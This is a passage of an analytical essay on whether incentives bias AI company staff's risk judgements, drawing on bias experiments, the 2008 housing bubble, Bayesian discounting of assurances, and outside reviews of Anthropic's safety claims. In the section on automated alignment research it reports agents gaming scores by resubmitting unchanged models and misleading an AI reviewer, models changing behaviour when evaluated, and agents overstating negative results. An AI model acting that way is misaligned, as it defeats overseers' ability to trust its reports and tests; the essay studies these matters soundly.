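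How the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's result, and some a base payment plus whatever the client chose to give them as future business. Those on the flat fee still leaned towards their clients, though they gained nothing by it. This is a problem for the suggestion that AI companies should pay safety staff in cash instead of shares. A researcher without shares would have less reason to ignore her own judgement, but working for the company might bias that judgement anyway. The experiment can't settle the point, because it had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, and a few dollars are a poor substitute for shares that could make someone rich.

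Moore and colleagues found a smaller effect among professionals. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the audited company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors were probably on their guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor bias and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a court convicted it of obstructing justice. Their clients were also imaginary, whereas a real client can take its business elsewhere.

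After the accounting scandals of that period, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't realize how much conflicts of interest have compromised them. The advisers' mistaken guesses about their own bias support this. They also make it harder to rely on the Anthropic employee's impression that owning shares had not affected their arguments.

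### A wish or a habit of thought

These experiments show that people come to believe what suits their side, but not that they believe it because they want to. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people have given up the role, when they no longer have a motive to favour that side. An advocate who has spent an hour looking for arguments for one side may simply have more of them in mind.

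Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the wider research and describe a similar difficulty. People usually already believe what they want to be true. Suppose an Anthropic researcher quickly dismisses a paper claiming that the company's safeguards will fail. She may do so because she wants the safeguards to work, but she may also have seen them work in a hundred tests, which would make it reasonable to suspect the paper. Her behaviour would look the same in either case.

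Researchers can partly separate the effects of people's prior beliefs from those of their wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the quality of an invented study of the policy. Only some participants knew the study's results. Both prior beliefs and wishes affected participants' judgements.

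Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning is real and that the basic effect has replicated many times, but they are much less sure when it occurs and how it works. People remember welcome facts slightly better than unwelcome ones. A well-known finding is that people revise their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, but critics argue that this may come from how the experiments were designed.

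Whether a wish or a habit of thought has distorted a company's judgement may matter little to someone deciding how far to trust it, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If money is the cause, the company should change how it pays people. If the cause is years spent on one side of an argument, it would do better to assign some staff to argue against each release. Those staff would presumably become biased in the other direction, and executives could hear both cases.

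### Bankers who bought houses

People in these experiments held their roles for hours or days, but before the 2008 financial crisis, thousands of people built careers on the belief that American mortgages were safe. Banks bundled the mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices collapsed, many people assumed the bankers had known what was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested that assumption by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

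A manager who sold mortgage securities earned his bonus whether or not he thought house prices would hold, so his optimism at work revealed little about his beliefs. His decisions about his own housing revealed more, because his home was probably a large part of his wealth and his employer didn't pay him more for owning an expensive one. If he privately expected a crash, he could have kept selling securities while getting rid of his own second home, or at least not buying one.

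Cheng and colleagues sampled mid-level managers who attended the industry's largest conference in 2006, because these managers were close to the mortgage market and made many of the important decisions. They traced the managers' homes through public property records. They then compared the managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing: stock analysts at similar firms, who also received large bonuses in those years, and lawyers who did not specialise in property.

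House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by over 30% by the end of 2011. To test whether managers foresaw this, Cheng and colleagues checked whether they sold before the fall. Since few people can time a crash exactly, the study also used a weaker test, whether managers avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006. It found little evidence of either. The managers bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses, and their property did significantly worse than that of the analysts and lawyers. Managers whose firms' shares performed badly in the crisis did particularly poorly.

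Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy", pointing to a mansion belonging to the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that had bet against mortgage securities. People buy houses for pleasure and status, whatever they expect prices to do. But a mansion may be a small part of a hedge fund founder's wealth, while a mid-level manager's home usually isn't. The comparison with analysts also helps answer the objection, because analysts too had bonuses to spend and presumably liked big houses. Cheng and colleagues concede a more serious gap. They couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing shares.

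The study is good evidence against the theory that these managers knowingly sold securities they expected to fail. It is much weaker evidence that their jobs distorted their beliefs, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. Cheng and colleagues also allow that someone who reasoned perfectly from the information available might have missed the bubble.

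Of these studies, this is still the closest model for AI companies, because it studies well-paid specialists whose firms profited from something that could harm everyone. One difference is that many people at AI companies openly say that disaster is possible. The equivalent of the bankers' optimism is their trust in the safety plan. Cheng and colleagues cite an anecdote that prominent traders didn't believe house prices could fall everywhere in the country at once. That assumption makes a bundle of mortgages from many places look safe, just as a stack of safeguards looks safe assuming they are unlikely to fail together. The traders were wrong, though they may have believed this sincerely, with their own money at risk.

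### Bias in published results

A company's interests can also distort what it publishes without changing what anyone believes. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, which combines results from medical research. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks for poor methods, such as whether researchers had properly randomised the patients, did not explain the difference.

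The review can't show whether sponsors deceived anyone, deceived themselves or did neither. A manufacturer might test its drug against a weak dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Or it might pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, so the results could be both favourable and correct. AI companies similarly choose many of the tests for their own models and decide which results to report. A reader has reason to discount favourable results from such tests, even if she thinks everyone involved is honest.

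### How much bias to expect at AI companies

The research that Hutmacher and colleagues review is consistent with Kunda's view that wishes influence belief most where the evidence is ambiguous. Bias at an AI company should therefore vary with the claim. If staff overrate a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, someone may break it within days of release, so their confidence in the filter should be more reliable than their confidence in a method for aligning superintelligence.

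How strongly people reason towards what they want probably also depends on how much the belief matters to their self-image. Hutmacher and colleagues consider this a plausible main influence, though they say researchers need to test it further. A researcher who left a university because she thought Anthropic was the responsible company has more to lose by changing her mind than one who came for the salary. This fits with the Anthropic employee's view that prestige and friends distort judgement more than money does, and with the finding that advisers leaned towards their clients even when paid a flat fee.

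Personal danger may not be enough to keep beliefs about AI risk accurate. If AI kills everyone, it will also kill the people who built it, which gives them a strong reason to get the answer right. But the managers in the housing study had much of their own wealth at stake and still bought at the wrong time. Most employees of AI companies have a weaker incentive than those managers did, because a manager who correctly expected a crash could protect himself by selling his house, while an AI researcher who correctly expected a catastrophe would have no similar way to escape it.

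Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks her resignation would reduce that risk by one part in 100,000. By resigning, she would give up her career to improve her own chance of survival by one in a million. She might reasonably stay even if she were frightened, so her staying is weak evidence of what she believes. A mistaken belief about the risk would also have almost no effect on her own survival, which depends mostly on what other people do. Executives who decide whether to release a model have more influence over their own survival, so personal danger should give them a stronger incentive than their staff to judge the risk accurately.

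The size of the bias is harder to estimate, but the studies allow a rough guess. If the debaters' 7-point gap was split evenly between the two sides, having a side moved a belief from 50% to about 46.5% or 53.5%. The same shift in the odds would lower an unbiased 10% estimate of catastrophe to 8.8%. The law students' gap was much larger, equivalent to one side doubling the odds and the other halving them. Halving the odds would lower the 10% estimate to about 5%.

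Years at a company could bias someone's beliefs more than an hour spent on a case, so these figures aren't an upper limit. But they suggest that incentives are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. Nate Soares's estimate was above 90%, and going from 90% to 10% would mean dividing the odds by 81. A bias that halved a company's estimate of the risk could still affect whether it releases a model.

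Anthropic benefits if people think that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic is unusually careful, so the bias could lead its employees to overestimate both the danger and the company's carefulness. A critic who looks only for low estimates of the risk would miss this bias.

### A study that would settle it

Jasmine Sun's interviews and leogao's impressions of his colleagues at OpenAI describe what AI staff think at a single point in time. To find out whether the job changes their beliefs, researchers would have to survey the same people before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave, and also follow similar people who never join.

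The questions should cover more than the chance of catastrophe. Researchers could ask how much the company's existence raises or lowers that chance, and how likely its alignment methods are to work on the next generation of models. They can't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, but they could pay for predictions about the near future, such as whether outsiders will break a new safeguard within three months. An independent organisation would have to keep the answers secret from employers, or staff might say what they thought their managers wanted to hear.

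To control for what employees learn inside the company, researchers could compare their beliefs with those of the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in. If the evaluators get enough access, they will see much of the same evidence while working for someone else.

Asking people again after they leave the company would help to separate knowledge from the influence of the job, because they keep most of what they learned but no longer have a reason to defend it. If their views move back towards those of outsiders, the job was probably affecting them. Unchanged views wouldn't rule out bias, since Spamann's and the debaters' results suggest that a bias can outlast the role that caused it. People who were laid off would be a better test than people who resigned, because those who resigned may have left when they changed their minds.

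Random assignment would be better still. A company's research fellowship often has more qualified applicants than places, so the company could choose among them by lottery. Those who lost would be similar, on average, to those who won, apart from the job.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Suppose individual estimates of the risk normally rise or fall by around 20 percentage points over two years, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points. They would need about 250 people who joined a company and 250 who did not. If one in 20 graduate students in machine learning eventually joined such a company, the researchers would have to survey 5,000 students at the start to get 250 who joined. Surveying only people with job offers would be far cheaper, but it might come too late to record their original views.

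## Judging whether a plan would work, and when its authors matter

Nobody has yet tracked AI researchers as they start and leave their jobs to measure how the work changes them, so readers have to judge a safety plan without knowing how biased its authors are. This doesn't matter for the parts whose reasoning readers can check themselves, but they have to take the authors' word for the rest.

### Arguments a reader can check

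Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* begins with a man called Arthur hearing two equally surprising claims about rocks, both made without supporting arguments. He judges the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, 90% probable, and the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, 10% probable. That is sensible while Arthur has only their reputations to go on. But suppose both then set out full technical cases, and Arthur understands them, looks up the references and finds the cases equally good. Barry's fame should now count for very little, because it was useful only as a sign that he probably had good reasons, and Arthur has now seen the reasons.

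In probability terms, the argument screens off the author, meaning that once Arthur knows how good the argument is, learning who made it no longer changes the probability that its conclusion is true. The same is true of facts that discredit the author. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof and finds no gap can ignore the fact that a company stands to make billions of dollars from it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people can't do without authority completely, partly because an expert may know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

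Logic textbooks use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for rejecting an argument because of the arguer's situation, such as what he stands to gain. The philosopher Douglas Walton discussed a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. If the child answers "but you smoke", the medical evidence against smoking is as strong as before, though the child has some reason to wonder whether the parent believes it. Walton thought that questioning a speaker's motives could be reasonable when listeners have to rely on his word. For example, a lawyer may ask a witness who says he saw an accident whether the defendant is paying him, because the jury did not see it.

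Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, asked in 2001 how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. She can listen to their arguments, but she may not understand them well enough to judge. Goldman lists other evidence she can use, including the experts' interests and biases, their past record, and how many other experts agree with them. By his account, a reader who can't follow the technical case for a safety plan can reasonably ask who pays its authors, though she would be wrong to think the answer refutes the case.

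### What Anthropic asks readers to take on trust

Outsiders can check some parts of Anthropic's RSP but not others. One part they can check is its argument against promising to stop alone, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. They can ask how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, whether a stop would push governments to act, and whether a company that stopped could still do useful safety research on the models it already had. They may conclude that the argument is weak, but Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic doesn't make it weaker.

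The filters that block help with biological weapons are harder to classify, because outsiders can test them by trying to trick Claude but can't see whether Anthropic applies them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters went into use in May 2025, but that contractor chats ran without them until April 2026. The public learned of this gap because Anthropic disclosed it in August, in one of the Risk Reports it now publishes alongside the RSP. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

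An employee who said in 2025 that the filters covered everything would therefore have been sincere but wrong. A reader who relies on a company's word needs the company not only to be honest, but also to look for its own mistakes and find them.

Risk Reports also rate how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and much of the evidence for the ratings comes from tests the company designs, runs and grades. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low" but, according to the same commentary, with little conviction, because the best tests had become too easy. If a model passes a test completely, Anthropic can't tell from the result whether the model is just above the level that matters or far beyond it, so it has to rely more on its staff's judgement. The authors therefore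 matter more to this rating than they did when the tests were hard.

The authors matter most for the promise to delay a highly capable model, because that promise depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A reader can't check a decision that the company's leaders haven't made yet. She can only consider what they have done before, what they would lose by delaying, and who could overrule them.

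Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint directors, could supply some outside judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees can ask for an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so in August. He thought they should next time.

### How much to discount an assurance

A reader who suspects bias should give a company's assurance less weight, and simple arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose, for illustration, that she initially thinks a model's risk is equally likely to be low or high, and that a careful assessor would report "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high. Given 100 low-risk models and 100 high-risk ones, he would report "low risk" for 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. So when he reports "low risk", she should be about 82% confident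 that he is right (90 out of 110).

A biased assessor might say "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. He would call 165 of the same 200 models low-risk and be right about 95 of them, so his assurance should raise her confidence only to 58%. An assessor who always says "low" gives her no information, so she should stay at 50%.

| Assessor | Says "low" when risk is low | Says "low" when risk is high | Chance that risk is low after he says "low" | Chance that risk is low after he says "high" |
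|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Biased | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Always reassuring | 100% | 100% | 50% | he never says it |

Discovering bias can therefore remove the support an assurance gave, but it can't turn the assurance into evidence of danger. Suppose a reader trusted a company's report, raised her confidence that the risk was low from 50% to 82%, and then found proof that the company would have written "low" whatever its tests had shown. She should go back to 50%. To go below 50%, she would need to think that the company says "low" more often when the risk is high than when it is low. That might be true of a company that publishes reassuring reports only when it is worried. If a company faked a test result because its model failed the test, discovering the lie also reveals the failure. That failure is evidence of danger, and would have been equally strong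 evidence if the company had admitted it.

Going back to an initial estimate is not very reassuring if that estimate was pessimistic. A reader who started with a 20% chance that the risk was low would move to 53% on the careful assessor's word and to 25% on the biased one's. Someone who thinks a method for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to work on the first serious attempt can stay doubtful without accusing anyone of insincerity or bias.

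Bias matters much less when the news is bad. The biased assessor in the table hardly ever says "high" when the risk is low, so when he does, the reader should take him almost as seriously as she would the careful assessor. So Anthropic's disclosure about its filters deserves nearly full weight, since the company had nothing obvious to gain by it. Its general warnings about AI deserve a little less, because a company that markets itself as the careful AI company may benefit when people are afraid.

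Even evidence that a reader has checked can mislead her if the company chose what to show. Suppose that an unsafe model passes any given test half the time, and a company publishes five tests that its model passed. If the company ran only those five, an unsafe model had about a 3% chance of passing them all. If it ran ten and published five passes, an unsafe model had about a 62% chance of passing at least five. Outsiders could repeat the five published tests and get the same results either way. To interpret those results, they need to know how many tests the company ran, and they usually have to rely on the company to tell them.

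### Alignment research with a score to improve

Some of the direct evidence from 2026 on the companies' shared plan comes from Anthropic's experiment in automated alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Groups of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one failure, such as deception, in small open models. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and read one another's results. They could use almost any training method that took about half an hour on one chip, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

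The agents were trying to raise a score based on three to five tests of the failure. The result on each test is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the new training closed. Chen and colleagues combined these results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This prevents an agent from scoring well by fixing only the easiest symptom.

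For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents didn't know about. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always reduced bad behaviour when another AI system tried to provoke it in conversation. These are successes for one step of the companies' plan, but they depended on having several different tests. When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

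Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. That lack of feedback, more than the researchers' ability, is probably why on three of the seven failures no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

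Picking the best of 150 results also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three percentage points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The tests that played no part in picking the winner are better evidence.

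The part of the study most relevant to the companies' plan is also the hardest to check. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples, and raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and kept the one that did best on the same audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, so anyone with a few chips can repeat the work on small open models. Only Anthropic has the early version of Opus 4.8, so readers have to trust the company for this result.

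A monitor, itself running on Opus 4.8, found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues chose to report came from cheating. But the rate includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

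Chen and colleagues say the results may not apply to problems without good tests. When a kind of failure is new, the agents have no score to raise. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each attempt to fix one would take far longer than half an hour. The tests may also become less informative. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour accordingly. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made Opus 4.8 more aware of being tested, but this check was only as good as their measure of that awareness.

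### Research with no score

The same model did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and chips for its experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

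The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. They scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the graders were confident in both decisions. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then rejected them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours, both had given up their most ambitious aims. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing text. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

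The agents presented negative results as findings even though their experiments were too small to support them, a habit that would be especially dangerous in safety research. Suppose a researcher is 50% sure that a model is scheming, and runs a test that would detect a scheming model only 20% of the time. If the test finds nothing, she should still be 44% sure that the model is scheming. An agent that reported "we found no evidence of scheming" would be telling the truth, but a hurried manager might think the question settled.

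The study is limited by its very small sample of two papers and by its graders, who knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, so they were not unique to Claude. More capable models have come out since, and the team planned to test some of them.

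The two studies bear on the dispute over how much alignment research depends on judgement. Jan Leike argued that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time. The agents in the second study did all the other work and still produced nothing the graders would accept. This supports the reply that the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. The first study supports Leike's optimism about any part of alignment that people can turn into a good set of tests, though somebody still has to design those tests, as people did in that study.

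Kirgis and colleagues come mostly from universities and independent institutes and have less commercial stake in the answer than Anthropic does. That is a reason to trust their choice of papers, which readers can't check, but it matters little for the parts readers can check. They released the logs and the agent's paper for one of the two projects, and they invite other experts to grade it.

### Outside reviews of the companies' work

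METR, the testing organisation that proposed policies like the RSP in 2023, has reviewed some of Anthropic's reasoning in detail. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

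Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff about the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people judge such things badly, as METR's earlier research had shown. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down. A small sample can be a serious problem by itself. If a company asks 20 people whether a model could do their job and all say no, the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

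METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field since its release. But METR thought Anthropic's evidence alone gave readers too little reason to believe this. It reached both judgements without discussing anyone's motives. Bias or tiredness could have led an analyst to miscount the missing answer, and the correction would be the same in either case.

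The review is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's plan would work for superintelligence, since it covers one kind of risk from existing models. It is better evidence about how reliable the company's assessments are. If Anthropic can overstate its case when it turns out to be right, it might also do so when it is wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge whole companies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six categories, using absolute standards, so every company could get an A. Grades were lowest in "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the previous edition. The rise from D to D+ is too small to mean much, because the panel has a new member and the grades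 are averages.

The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher than the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A company might find a hidden objective in its model and not know how to remove it.

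That objection is an argument, and a reader can weigh it whoever made it. A D+ is closer to Barry's flat assertion about rocks. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator, so outsiders can't tell how the evidence led to the mark. A reader therefore has to consider how reliable the graders are, as she would with a company. The Institute campaigns for limits on AI. It organised the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, and one indicator in another category is whether a company endorsed that call. Reviewers such as David Krueger and Stuart Russell had also warned about AI for years before grading any company, so a low mark from them is less surprising, and so less informative, than one from optimists would be.

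The category also measures things other than adequacy. Two of its four indicators measure how much safety research a company publishes and how well it supports research elsewhere. A company could do well on both and still have a plan that fails. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public material and that only five of the nine companies answered the Institute's survey. The Institute admits that it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before companies disclosed most of the year's containment failures. Those failures are direct evidence that some safeguards don't work as their developers expect.

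### What would settle the question

A company could make its plan much easier to judge by stating in advance what would show that the plan was failing. The Index's reviewers complain that companies rarely give numerical thresholds, which leaves outsiders unsure what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in papers to test whether reviewers find them. A company using this test could promise that if its reviewers found fewer than 80% of the errors, it would not rely on AI-written alignment research to approve a new model. Readers could dispute the 80%, but they would know what the company had claimed, and the company would find it hard to explain away a failure.

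Companies could also publish predictions before each new model. Chen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by making their agents write up each method and lock the text before seeing its score. They also suggest training a model to forecast which failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems, based on the previous one. Suppose a company lists 20 kinds of misbehaviour and gives each a 5% chance of appearing in its next model. If four of them appear, the company was either wrong or very unlucky, because by its own figures there was only a 1.6% chance of four or more (assuming the failures are independent). The calculation is the same whether or not the company is honest, provided someone else decides whether each failure has appeared.

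Predictions are most useful when the two sides expect different results. Leike and Yudkowsky might both predict that the next Claude will do well on Anthropic's audits, so a good result wouldn't show who was right. It would be more useful to predict whether the improvements Chen and colleagues report would survive a long period of further training on other tasks, a question they mention but did not test. Someone who thinks the new training changes what a model is really aiming at should expect the improvements to last, while someone who thinks it teaches the model to look good on tests should expect many of them to fade.

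Finally, outsiders would have to check the important results with tests they chose themselves. In the earlier illustration, the reader was 58% confident after the biased company reported "low". If a careful outsider then ran his own tests and agreed, the reader's confidence could rise to 86%. It would rise much less if he had only read the company's results. The Index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because some developers pay their outside testers.

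There has been some progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part. The companies could keep some information secret, but METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the secret information, but they have the word of an organisation that has seen it and that was willing to criticise Anthropic publicly when reviewing the company's survey.

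None of this would test a plan on superintelligence before anyone builds it. But the companies plan to proceed one generation at a time, and their central assumption is that they can learn enough from each model to make the next one safe. Several generations of published forecasts would show how well they can do this. A company that had correctly predicted the failures of its last five models would have some basis for trusting its forecast about a sixth that was only slightly more capable, while a company that had been surprised by each new model would have very little.

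## How mixing the questions weakens critics and defenders

Forecasts and outside tests can show whether a safety plan works, but they won't help if the people arguing about the plan keep answering a different question. In September 2026 CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei began talking about Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says that Coxon disowned this account almost immediately, and that Amodei came closest to answering when he remarked on the chance of things going wrong.

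Critics swap one question for another at least as often as defenders do. Their arguments can consist entirely of true statements, and people who already agree with the conclusion seldom notice that it doesn't follow.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Salon (2024) asked why people who fear that AGI will cause a catastrophe are taking part in the race to build it. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a column from September 2026, says that if Anthropic's leaders are "truly frightened", they should explain why they aren't slowing down. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that a "doomer" like Amodei who keeps working on AGI must either be dishonest or corrupt, or have a "huge superiority complex" and think only he is enlightened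 enough to have the technology.

These critics judge whether the leaders believe their own warnings by whether they act as the critics would if they believed them. This assumes that a frightened person would stop building AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an OpenAI researcher who is frightened but keeps working. She thinks that OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without her, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down. Staying for a salary of six or seven figures may be selfish, but she isn't lying about her fear.

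LeCun's second explanation is closer to what the companies say about themselves, since each claims to be more careful than its rivals, but he leaves out the possibility that one of them is more careful.

Soares offers a better version of the argument. He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you could do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one "to *change the circumstances*". On this view, a company that says it is trapped in a race should be trying harder than anyone to end the race, and a critic can check whether it is. If it isn't, its leaders are failing to live up to their beliefs, but they may still hold those beliefs sincerely, as do many people who believe that flying harms the climate and fly anyway.

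Critics can also repair the argument by setting aside what the leaders believe. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares the companies to a neighbour, Tom, who announces that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in the building. His neighbours should call the police even if they suspect he is lying. The article is sceptical that AGI would kill everyone. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes a similar demand in its title. Amodei can't answer either article by proving he is sincere. He can reply that stopping Tom removes the danger, while stopping only Anthropic would leave its rivals at work. But that is a reason to apply the rule to all the companies.

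Anthropic argues that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up. The Mint columnist worries that under this logic "nothing can make it stop", which is a stronger criticism than the column's complaint about fear. Anthropic has since put off a training run, so it will delay in some circumstances, but outsiders still don't know what would make it stop for good. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Amodei wrote in November that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". He did not say how much autonomy would be too much, and asking him that would be more useful than asking whether he is really afraid.

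### Weak plans and profitable companies

Some critics think a plan is so weak that it must be public relations. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls this "safety-washing", and observes that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. But a good plan would also help them in these ways.

A weak plan is evidence of bad faith only if a sincere company would probably have written a stronger one. Nobody has a proven method for aligning superintelligence, so nearly every company's plan for it will be weak. If 95% of sincere companies and 99% of insincere ones would publish a weak plan, finding the weakness should raise a critic's suspicion of insincerity from 50% to only 51%. She would do better to look for a weakness the company could easily have fixed, such as a missing rule about who may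 use a model before its release. If 20% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would leave out such a rule, its absence should raise her suspicion from 50% to 75%.

People's views about which methods will work can also affect whom they consider honest. In an online debate about whether engineers should work at AI companies, one participant said the companies were only pretending to try to solve alignment. Another replied that this claim was probably the main source of their disagreement. He expected successful alignment research to look much like ordinary machine learning, so he thought the companies were trying. Someone who thinks that kind of research is hopeless will see the same work as pretense.

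Other critics argue that the companies' plans will fail because the companies profit from AI. Profit is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't determine whether a model can hide its objectives from a test. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* makes this point about the companies' warnings, saying that executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". The same is true of their reassurances. A critic has to explain how the profit would lead to the failure. For example, she might argue that the plan relies on a test the company grades itself, and that the company will pass models that should fail because failing them would delay a valuable product.

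Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes critics, mostly on the left, who "reflexively" dismiss Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare people. The writer shares much of their scepticism but thinks this response suits their assumptions too well. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that people who speak out against AI companies can also benefit, through podcasts, book deals and jobs in lobby groups, but that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

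Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a much better argument than its title suggests. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who talk about its "goals" are only describing regularities in its output. A description can't cause anything, so it can't lead the model to develop further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. If he is right, the warnings are mistaken regardless of who profits from them.

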